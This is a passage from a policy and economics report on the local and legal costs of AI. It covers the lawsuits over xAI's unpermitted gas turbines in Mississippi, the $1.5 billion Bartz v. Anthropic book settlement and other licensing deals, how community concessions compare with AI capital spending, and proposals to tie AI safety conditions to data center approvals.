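On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it wouldn't need air permits for the turbines, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The first three turbines arrived three days later. The counts below come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), later court filings and state records.

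| Date | Turbines known to be on site | What opponents and officials did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | |
| October 2025 | 18 | |
| April 2026 | 27 | The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act |
| May 2026 | 33 | The NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop them |
| June 2026 | 57 | Residents sued over noise, and the Justice Department backed xAI |
| July 2026 | 69 | The state and xAI agreed on a schedule for removal |

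The 69 turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts, as much as one of Mississippi's largest power plants. The NAACP argued that they weren't mobile in any ordinary sense. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to the plaintiffs' description in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, and xAI had laid concrete pads to support them. The Environmental Protection Agency ruled in early 2026 that such turbines need permits before they can run. A reporter's thermal drone footage showed some still operating nearly two weeks later, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, which helps represent the NAACP.

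xAI did apply for a permit for the permanent plant, which will have 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The state's permit board approved it unanimously on March 10, 2026, six days after xAI signed the White House pledge. The company's own application said the turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, and no resident spoke in favor at the meeting, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

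Opponents appealed, arguing that the area already fails the federal smog standard, so the board should have required xAI to pay for matching emissions cuts at other polluters. The board upheld its decision after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

### Noise, smog and two lawsuits

Neighbors blame the plant's noise for migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights. The mayor advised them to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). Gaffney found that the plant's $7 million sound wall did little to muffle the noise. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, bought her house for $79,000 and doesn't think her family could afford to move. The plaintiffs in the noise lawsuit seek to represent more than 10,000 people and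 also allege that the plant has lowered property values.

In its complaint about air pollution, the NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines alone could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The company had fitted the best-known control for nitrogen oxides to only the 14 smaller turbines. The complaint describes members who fear illness and spend less time outdoors, but it doesn't attribute any diagnosed disease to the plant. Such a link would be hard to prove in a region that already had bad air and high rates of asthma.

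The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit in June, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten national security. A Pentagon official said Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's request on October 19. On October 30 she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines don't qualify as mobile sources and that the state regulator's letter doesn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't order a shutdown.

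A fine alone might not have changed xAI's plans. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one continuing violation. If the court counted all 27 original turbines separately, the total could reach $1.2 billion a year. Based on Cleanview's revenue estimate, the 495 megawatts those turbines generate would support about $5 billion in revenue a year. An order to stop running them would therefore cost xAI much more than a fine. It would also block a frontier training site, which Masley says he has never seen happen.

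Under the July agreement, xAI began retiring the temporary turbines in August, although some may run up to five months past their original deadlines (Rozier 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The company reported that it had shut down 11 by the end of that month and says all 69 will be gone by July 2027. Environmental groups objected that the agreement allowed another year of illegal pollution (Memphis Flyer, *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*). As of November, the permit for the permanent plant was still in effect, the NAACP's lawsuit was still pending, and Musk had announced two more data centers at the site.

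### Who leaves the coalition and who joins

The Southaven turbines burn gas in Mississippi to supply electricity to Tennessee, so the divide between those who benefit and those who are harmed is unusually clear. Self-supply may have spared ratepayers around Memphis the cost of new plants and lines, while people in Mississippi got the noise and exhaust. But one company supplying its own power doesn't settle the regional dispute over bills, and Mississippi residents still ask who will pay for the other data centers that Entergy serves.

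xAI's plant probably caused more anger than most on-site plants would, because xAI put dozens of turbines half a mile from homes and didn't wait for permits. Another developer could build in a less populated county, fit pollution controls to every turbine, or use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle has ordered fuel cells for a large AI campus in New Mexico.

Compensation could, in principle, resolve most of the new grievances. If the 10,000 people in the noise suit live in about 4,000 homes worth $250,000 each, xAI could buy all the homes for $1 billion. That is about a month's revenue for a 1.2-gigawatt site at Cleanview's rate, though xAI may earn less. The NAACP can't be paid off this way, because penalties in such a suit go to the US Treasury and the group wants permits and pollution controls. xAI could obtain the permits and install the controls, but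 shutting down the turbines until it had done so would have delayed the company, which had brought them in to save time.

A data center that supplies all its own power removes ratepayers' strongest complaint, but much of that complaint remains if it keeps a backup grid connection or its plant is elsewhere. Burning gas on site also draws opposition from civil rights groups, environmental lawyers and neighbors who breathe the exhaust. These opponents are fewer than ratepayers, but federal law lets them sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Opponents of xAI's plant have so far won a schedule for removing turbines and the right to continue their lawsuit, but xAI went from 3 turbines to 69 in the plant's first year.

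## Copyright settlements and licensing payments

Federal law sets a range of damages that copyright owners can claim for each work copied illegally, whereas a data center's neighbors have to argue about what noise or a lost view is worth. Having a set range helped Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, settle with the owners of nearly half a million books at once for $1.5 billion.

### What the judge allowed

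The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company got them. In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded 196,640 pirated books from a collection called Books3, and that June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen). Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022.

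In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent major publishers "an email or two" about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

American law allows some copying without the owner's permission, under a rule called fair use. Alsup applied it separately to each thing Anthropic had done.

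| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Alsup's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models on the books | Yes | Training was "exceedingly transformative", and the authors didn't allege that Claude gave users copies |
| Scanned books it had bought | Yes | A digital copy replaced a paper one |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | No | It could have bought them, and it kept them even when it no longer wanted them for training |

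The authors argued that unlicensed training cost them licence fees. Alsup accepted that a market for such licences could develop, but ruled that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to it. When they also argued that AI models would produce a flood of competing books, he compared this to complaining that schoolchildren learn to write well.

In Coase's terms, the ruling gave Anthropic the right to train. It could train on a book after buying one secondhand copy, which pays the author nothing. The authors could sell only their piracy claims.

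Other judges don't have to follow Alsup's decision. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* describes a case that thirteen authors brought against Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but wrote that authors might often win if they could prove that AI-written works were damaging the market for their own.

### Why a class can settle at one price

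In the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup then decided who could sue together. He approved a class of those who owned the right to reproduce books Anthropic had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi. He refused a class for Books3, because the books were too hard to identify from its records, and one for scanned books, because he had ruled the scanning legal.

Every owner in the class had registered the book with the Copyright Office in time to claim statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require owners to prove what they lost. These damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but they can rise to $150,000 if the copying was willful or fall to $200 if the copier reasonably believed it was legal. A famous novelist and a forgotten textbook author therefore had the same kind of claim, and the same evidence would prove both, because one company had downloaded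 all the books in a few large batches. Alsup also allowed only one recovery per work, so an author and a publisher couldn't each collect in full.

Ignoring NorthPoint's $10,000 offer didn't commit a Hazle Township resident to anything, but a copyright owner who ignores the notice of a class settlement gives up the claim. Owners who opt out can sue on their own but can't stop the settlement for everyone else, so they have little to gain from holding out.

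The arrangement also helps the company. Alsup wrote that Anthropic probably couldn't remove the threat of liability without a class action. The authors needed one even more, because he thought there would probably be no case without it.

### What Anthropic could have owed

The final list had 482,460 works. The table multiplies that number by the sums the law allows.

| Sum per work | When it applies | Total |
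|---|---|---|
| $200 | The copier reasonably believed it was legal | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum for copying that wasn't willful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful copying | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum in statutory damages per book, and 2% of the maximum. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the theoretical liability above $70 billion, more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025. Before the list of books in the case was compiled, the company had warned that it could owe $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion. Judge Alsup replied that the size of the potential damages was no reason to refuse to certify a class.

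A jury could have awarded any amount from $750 to $150,000 per work. If those two amounts had been the only options, Anthropic would have expected to save money by settling if it thought the maximum had more than a 1.6% chance.

The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the class, and if Anthropic had won, most of them would have had no case worth bringing alone. A multibillion-dollar verdict might also have led to years of appeals, and judges can reduce an award they think is out of proportion to the harm.

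### What the settlement required

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays in four installments, and must pay the later ones early if it raises enough money from investors or sells shares to the public. In return, the owners gave up claims over past downloading, scanning, storage and training involving the listed books. Alsup had already ruled that the training was legal, so the release of the training claims protected Anthropic from a reversal on appeal.

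The release doesn't cover anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025, or its models' output, and it doesn't license future training on the books. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic doesn't need a licence to train on books it has bought.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies. It could keep its scans, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*.

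Anthropic did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. One objector asked for the deletion of AI models, and others wanted credit in Claude's answers or an end to training on scanned books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, overruled all of these objections because they asked for more than the settlement could provide (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

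Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. The statement doesn't mention Books3. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of all three collections, though he didn't say which of those models it had released.

When Anthropic stopped training on the pirated books, its models had what it called a "performance hit", and it looked for books of the same quality to buy. It had replaced the pirated library before it had to destroy the files, so the settlement probably deprived it of very little training data.

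### Who took the money

The list covers about 7% of the roughly seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, explains that many copies were duplicates and many others did not meet the registration rules. Several Italian publishers asked to join the class and were refused, as were people who had never registered their books.

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. Copyright owners outside the settlement keep their right to sue, but those who registered too late can't claim statutory damages, and the loss they can prove may be no more than the price of an ebook.

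By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. The owners of the remaining 40,000 or so works had done neither, and would give up their rights without payment unless they claimed later. The judge also accepted two late opt-outs, including one from an author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke.

The 91% figure shows that most owners will collect damages when they only have to fill out one form and don't have to approve of anything. It isn't evidence that almost all authors will let AI companies use their work for $3,000, because Anthropic had already copied the books and refusing the check wouldn't have undone that. An author could take the money and still want a ban on training.

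### The first checks

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. Several people appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). But PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reported that by mid-September both sides agreed the settlement had taken effect, unless the courts allowed a late appeal to go ahead. Two law firms that received no share of the legal fees have also appealed (Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

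The settlement administrator began sending payments in the week of November 23. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts the first payment at $2,203.56 per work for nearly 450,000 works. This is about 70% of the total, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), so each work should eventually receive around $3,150. The total stays above $3,000 per work after fees because owners didn't claim every work and the court awarded the lawyers much less than the $187.5 million they had requested. An author with a traditional publisher normally gets half of the payment.

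Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, which made the last $450 million it owed to authors due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). The company could pay them early because it had raised money to expand.

### Lawsuits that followed

Some authors thought the settlement paid far too little. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over pirated books. They chose not to sue as a class, and complained that the settlement gave authors about 2% of the legal maximum. A writer who wins outside a class action could receive up to $150,000 per book from each company.

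Even if every timely opt-out sued Anthropic and won the maximum, the company would owe only about $270 million. The opt-outs may gain from suing, but there are too few of them to change Anthropic's total piracy costs much.

Music publishers may be a bigger problem for Anthropic than book rights holders were. In January 2026 Universal, Concord and ABKCO accused the company of pirating more than 20,000 songs. The maximum damages allowed by law would be $3 billion, twice the book settlement, for about 4% as many works. The publishers are also large companies that can pay for a long lawsuit without forming a class.

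Writers also sued Apple and Salesforce over pirated books within weeks of the Anthropic deal. All these cases copy the successful approach in *Bartz* by challenging how a company got its material, regardless of how the company then used it. *Bartz* is a more limited model for settlements, because the settlement depended on proof of mass downloading, a catalog of the stolen books, timely registration and a judge willing to certify a class. A company that bought its books, or whose sources nobody can trace, has much less reason to pay $3,000 per book.

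The threat of piracy claims should also fade, because AI companies now know that piracy can cost over a billion dollars and that Judge Alsup considers scanning a purchased book legal. Companies that buy and scan books instead of pirating them won't build up new claims of this kind, so authors may not get another payment like this one for the models of 2027.

The settlement didn't end the wider campaign either. The law firm Banner Witcoff noted at the time that writers' and publishers' associations had their own AI lawsuits, including the Authors Guild's case against OpenAI. The Guild could help its members collect from Anthropic while suing another company for similar conduct.

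### What licences pay

Some rights holders have licensed their work in advance. Companies disclose few of the prices, and the larger figures below come from press reports or from the rights holders' statements to investors.

| Seller | Buyer | Payment | Did it end a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, 2024 | OpenAI | Up to $250 million over five years | No lawsuit to end |
| New York Times, 2025 | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | No, the Times kept suing OpenAI and Microsoft |
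| HarperCollins, 2024 | Probably Microsoft | $5,000 per book | No lawsuit to end |
| Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis, 2024 | Microsoft and others | About $75 million in one year | No lawsuit to end |
| Universal Music, 2025 | Udio | Undisclosed | Yes, Universal's own |
| Warner Music, 2025 | Suno | Undisclosed | Yes, Warner's own |

HarperCollins's fee of $5,000 per book for three years is more than rights holders received per pirated book in *Bartz*. The fee is split equally between author and publisher, according to Publishers Weekly. A used copy costs only a few dollars, but a licence provides clean digital files and removes the risk that a higher court will disagree with Alsup's ruling on training. News licences often let a chatbot show recent articles to users, which that ruling doesn't cover.

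Film studios have licensed less of their work to AI companies. Lionsgate gave the video company Runway access to its film library in 2024 so that Runway could build a model for the studio's own use. Disney and Universal Pictures sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. That December, Disney agreed to let OpenAI's video app Sora use more than 200 of its characters, but the deal ended when OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora.

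Unlike the *Bartz* settlement, the music deals changed products. Udio and Suno generate songs from written requests. When Udio settled with Universal, it stopped users from downloading their songs. Suno's settlement came with a promise to release models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones.

Record labels could ask for this because three of them own most popular recordings, and a company licensing popular songs can't easily do without any one of them. But the labels used their power to get a share of AI music rather than end it. They now earn more if the licensed products succeed, much as Pennsylvania landowners earn more if drilling continues. Song generators also aren't frontier AI, so retiring them doesn't slow frontier AI development.

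### Why one author usually can't sell

If a company licensed half a million books through separate contracts, and each contract took $500 of staff and legal time, the paperwork would cost $250 million before any author received a fee. A publisher with 50,000 titles needs only one negotiation with the AI company, although it may still have to ask its authors. Anthropic argued in court that bargaining with individual owners would cost more than the books were worth to it. Alsup noted that every AI company known to have bought books had paid by the batch, by category or at ordinary retail prices.

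Individual authors are also easy to replace. Alsup accepted that Anthropic needed hundreds of thousands of books to train a model, or millions if it used only books, but it didn't need any particular one. Most books are worth almost no more for training than the next best alternative, so a lone author has almost no bargaining power, even if the whole collection is worth billions.

Many authors don't control whether their work is licensed. HarperCollins let its authors choose whether to join its deal, but some academics learned only afterwards that Taylor & Francis had sold access to their work.

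### Rights holders who refuse

Daniel Kibblesmith, a comedy writer, was offered $2,500 as the author's half of the HarperCollins fee for a children's book. He called the offer abominable and said he would probably agree for a billion dollars, which was mostly a way of refusing, like the $999,999 answers in Heatmap's poll.

It's hard to tell how many creators share his view. More than 10,000 artists signed a statement in October 2024 that companies must not be allowed to train AI on creative work without a licence, and 88% of people who answered the British government's online survey on copyright and AI wanted companies to need a licence in every case. Neither group is a random sample. A standard fee won't settle the grievance of creators who want control over each use or no AI training at all. Neither figure separates them from creators who want to be paid, since someone who demands a licence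 may intend to sell one.

Courts have rarely awarded rights holders more than money. Before the songs lawsuit of 2026, music publishers asked a California judge to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while an earlier case continued. She refused in March 2025 because they hadn't shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't put right later. Anthropic had already agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics. The irreparable harm test makes it harder for owners who sell licences to stop training, because a named price gives the court a reason to award money and let the training continue.

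GEMA, a German society that collects fees for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and ordered the company to stop storing and reproducing them and to pay damages. OpenAI could appeal. The order restricts what a model may contain, but it covers only those nine songs and doesn't forbid training in general.

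When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models that contain its articles. American judges can order the destruction of illegal copies, but whether a model counts as one is disputed. A serious chance of such an order would give an AI company reason to pay far more than statutory damages.

If a higher court ruled that training requires permission, copyright owners would gain a right to refuse, which Alsup said they didn't have. AI companies would have to license a great deal of text or remove it from future models. An owner who refused every offer could keep a book out of those models but couldn't stop a company from training without it. The companies would be in serious trouble only if most of the large owners refused at once, and many of those owners are already selling licenses.

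## The size of concessions compared with AI spending

Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement is about nine times the size of NorthPoint's offer to Hazle Township, but it equals about eight days of Anthropic's recent revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion from July through September 2026, or roughly $184 million a day, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Most payments to data center towns are much smaller than that relative to the size of the projects.

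### What the largest AI companies spend

Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Some of this has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. But Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

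Anthropic has signed contracts to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. About half falls due by 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions make up $213.8 billion of the total. Adding Anthropic's total to the other companies' spending would probably count some computers twice, because cloud companies build data centers and rent them to AI developers.

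Epoch AI projects that one campus with 304 megawatts of computers will cost $11.5 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt. The research firm Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). For data centers using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, Foxconn estimated up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The comparisons below use $38 billion, and a higher figure would make the concessions look even smaller.

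Yearly payments are best compared with the yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of AI data center capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about $8.5 billion. This includes electricity, taxes and a yearly share of the price of the chips and buildings. The cost would be about $13 billion if the chips lasted only three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

### One-time payments

| Concession | Amount | Compared with | Ratio |
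|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation center, Saline | $10 million | $43 billion campus | 0.02% |
| Settlement, Saline Township | $14 million | The same campus | 0.03% |
| Community grants, Pike County | $80 million | About $300 billion for 8 gigawatts | 0.03% |
| Household cash offered in Hazle Township | $45 million | $38 billion, assuming 1 gigawatt | 0.1% |
| Community funds, Lancaster | $20 million | $6 billion project | 0.3% |
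| Community support offered in DeForest | $50 million | $12 billion campus | 0.4% |
| Settlement with book authors and publishers | $1.5 billion | $17 billion, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | 9%, or eight days' revenue |

DeForest's offer looks more generous than Saline's partly because the two project costs cover different things. QTS (2025), the developer, told DeForest residents it expected to invest $12 billion. That is less than $8 billion per gigawatt for a 1.6-gigawatt campus, so it probably leaves out the computers, which a tenant would buy. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost $61 billion, and the $50 million offer would be 0.08% of that.

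The size of the book settlement relative to Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on the date. When Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, in the third quarter of 2025, its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so the settlement equaled about 100 days of revenue. Its revenue has since grown about twelvefold. Comparing the payment with revenue also makes it look easier to afford than it is. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The settlement equals 61% of its adjusted operating profit for that quarter, which was about $2.5 billion and leaves out costs such as stock-based pay.

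### Yearly payments

| Payment | Amount per year | Compared with the yearly cost of | Ratio | Is it a gift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to Hazle Township's budget | $7 million for 15 years | An assumed 1 gigawatt, $8.5 billion | 0.08% | Yes |
| Thompson's proposal of $10,000 per DeForest resident | $115 million | 1.6 gigawatts, $13.6 billion | 0.8% | Yes |
| Property tax in Lancaster, by a campaign group's estimate | $2 million to $7 million | 300 megawatts, $2.6 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | No, an ordinary tax |
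| AEP Ohio's 85% minimum charge, at an assumed $10 per kilowatt per month | $51 million | 500 megawatts, $4.3 billion | 1.2% | No, a price for service |

A tariff gives ratepayers something extra only when it makes the data center pay costs that ratepayers would otherwise have covered. In the earlier example of a 500-megawatt site that used half its contracted power, raising the minimum from 65% to 85% shifted $1 million a month onto the data center. That is $12 million a year, or 0.3% of the site's yearly cost, and no costs shift if the site uses all the power it contracted for.

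Thompson put his proposal at 3.8% of revenue, but in the table it is 0.8% of cost. He seems to have counted only the landlord's revenue. In *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, the newsletter writer occamedge estimates from public leases that a developer receives about $150 million a month per gigawatt. For DeForest that would be $2.9 billion a year, close to Thompson's $3 billion. The tenant's chips cost far more than the rent, so a payment that takes a noticeable share of QTS's income would be a minor expense for the AI company renting the building.

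### What $146,000 a household would buy

A developer could afford to pay much more than NorthPoint offered. Paying each of Hazle's roughly 4,500 eligible households $146,000, the mean price named in Heatmap's poll, would cost $657 million. Median household income there is about $60,000, according to TechSpot, so each payment would equal almost two and a half years of median income, compared with two months under NorthPoint's offer.

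Most people in Heatmap's sample said they would refuse any sum, so if Hazle's residents resemble them, the money still wouldn't win over a majority.

| Payment per household | Total | Share of a $38 billion campus | Households won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $45 million | 0.1% | About a quarter at most |
| $146,000 | $657 million | 1.7% | Less than half |
| $999,999, the survey's maximum | $4.5 billion | 12% | Less than half |

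Spending in the last row is a hundred times that in the first, but it wins over at most another quarter of the town. People who won't sell limit what money can do here far more than the developer's budget does.

Some of those people might agree to move, even if no price would persuade them to live near a data center. If houses in Hazle cost $200,000 on average, buying all 4,500 would cost $900 million, or 2.4% of the campus's cost, though the developer would then own most of a town. Buying only the closest few hundred would cost far less and would help the people with the most to lose, but it wouldn't help opponents in the rest of the county.

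### What a month's delay costs

Developers have a strong reason to pay if payment saves time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States over twelve years. It puts the data center's total value at about $10 billion and estimates how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

| Setback | Loss for a 100-megawatt site |
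|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |

Phillips-Robins and his coauthors estimate that such a site brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A month's delay costs much less than that, because the site earns most of the money later and postpones many of its expenses. They warn that the model depends on contestable assumptions and is more useful for broad patterns than for exact figures.

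The three-month figure works out to about $59 million a month. If the loss grows in proportion to the site's size, the loss for a gigawatt site would be roughly $590 million a month.

A more cautious estimate starts from Cleanview's revenue figure of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) gives a similar figure of more than $10 million. Subtracting Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt from the midpoint of Cleanview's range leaves a yearly profit of about $2.5 million per megawatt. A one-gigawatt data center would therefore forgo about $210 million in profit for each month it opened late.

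Hazle's entire $165 million package costs as much as eight days of delay at a 1-gigawatt campus at the higher estimate, or 24 days at the lower one. Saline's $14 million settlement costs as much as half a day to a day and a half of delay at the 1.4-gigawatt site there.

These sums give the most a developer should pay for a payment that is certain to work. If a delay would cost *L*, and a payment lowers the chance of that delay by *p*, the developer should pay no more than

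*p* × *L*

If an offer makes a one-year delay 10 percentage points less likely, it is worth $250 million to $540 million for a gigawatt, because *L* is about $2.5 billion on the cautious estimate and $5.4 billion in the Phillips-Robins model. Even a small reduction in the odds of a delay would justify more than NorthPoint offered. But if the offer offends residents and makes a delay more likely, *p* is negative, and the developer would do better not to make it.

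The company that negotiates with a town may also have less at stake than its tenant. A landlord charging $150 million a month in rent would lose at most $1.8 billion in a year, so a 10-point better chance of avoiding that loss would be worth no more than $180 million to it, which is close to the size of the Hazle package. If NorthPoint would earn rent on similar terms, it may already have offered about as much as it sensibly could, and any larger payment would have to come from Amazon.

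In Iowa, QTS is paying the transmission company ITC Midwest $55 million to finish a power line for a 1-gigawatt campus four months early, Energy Central reports. That is about $14 million a month, far below any of the estimates above. But it is only a lower limit on what the time was worth to QTS, which may have been willing to pay much more, and the campus may not need all its power at first. QTS is paying slightly more for those four months than it offered the village of DeForest.

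Computing capacity that is already running is very expensive. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 megawatts at Colossus, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). An AI company that has to rent like this while it waits for its own site has a strong reason to want local disputes to end quickly. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that the company still has more demand than it can supply.

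### When demands would be large enough to matter

Payments to towns are hardest to afford at small sites, because the cost depends on how many people live nearby, not on how much computing the site holds. Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion each on average, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A package the size of Hazle's would take 11% of that average, and paying $146,000 to each of 4,500 households would take 43%. Frontier campuses are large and often stand where few people live, so their owners can most easily pay.

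Payments to towns would remain affordable even if every host demanded them. The top of Epoch AI's projection for late 2027 is 30 gigawatts. Paying neighbors $657 million per gigawatt would cost about $20 billion, less than 3% of what the four largest spenders will invest in 2026.

Ratepayers' claims are also small compared with AI spending. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of capacity costs for 2028/29 to data centers, which is less than 1% of the four companies' capital expenditure this year. Across four auctions it attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or about fifteen days of the companies' spending. Data centers already pay part of these sums, and smaller data center owners would share the rest with the four companies. If the companies don't cover these costs, it is more likely because no rule requires them to than because they lack the money.

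Concessions would become large if they went to the whole country. Paying each of about 130 million American households $1,000 a year would cost $130 billion annually, or 18% of the four companies' 2026 capital expenditure. A campaign to compensate opponents who live far from any data center would have to ask for something on this scale. Over time, a share of revenue would matter more than any fixed sum, because it would grow with the industry.

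Changes in state policy can also cost a developer far more than a community fund. In the Phillips-Robins model, losing state tax breaks and paying double for electricity would together cost the developer of a one-gigawatt site about $7.8 billion. That is nearly fifty times the Hazle package but only about 8% of the site's value. A developer who could avoid a one-year delay by giving up its state tax breaks would gain financially, which suggests that states could ask for much more than they do if they can speed up approval.

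Concessions may be harder to afford than a comparison with capital expenditure suggests, because the companies have already committed much of their cash. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the past year, down 70% from a year earlier. A new cost equal to 1% of their capital expenditure would use about 12% of that remaining cash. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If investors became less willing to lend, even moderate demands could force companies to build less. That doesn't seem imminent, since an August 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

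The same commitments give objectors more bargaining power. Some of Anthropic's contracts make it pay even for computing it doesn't use. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors expect that fixed delivery schedules could leave chips in warehouses when a site has no power. A town that can delay such a site for a year could demand more than any town has received so far, if its residents want a deal.

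## Attaching AI safety conditions to data center approvals

Objectors who can delay a frontier AI data center for a year could ask the AI company for safety commitments instead of money. The company could agree to report dangerous incidents, protect its models from theft, let outsiders test them, or stop training when a government orders it to. These terms would address the concerns of some objectors whom money can't satisfy, and the power to halt training would give governments a direct way to slow frontier AI development.

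Governments can impose AI safety conditions on data centers in four ways. A town can attach them to zoning approval, a state can tie them to a tax exemption, a government that owns land can put them in a lease, and Congress can write them into national law. Only the federal government has come close to doing any of these, when it planned to lease out its own land.

### Leases of federal land

President Biden signed executive order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could build data centers able to train frontier models. Companies would compete for leases on these sites.

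Some of the lease terms were the usual concessions. The company would pay for everything, including new transmission lines, and would bring enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour. Other terms concerned AI itself. The company had to follow security standards that covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and take part in regular government assessments of models developed or run at the site. It also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to help evaluate those models for national security and other significant risks.

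Even so, the order set no consequences for a model that did badly in an evaluation and gave no official the power to stop a training run. It was mainly meant to speed up construction, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027.

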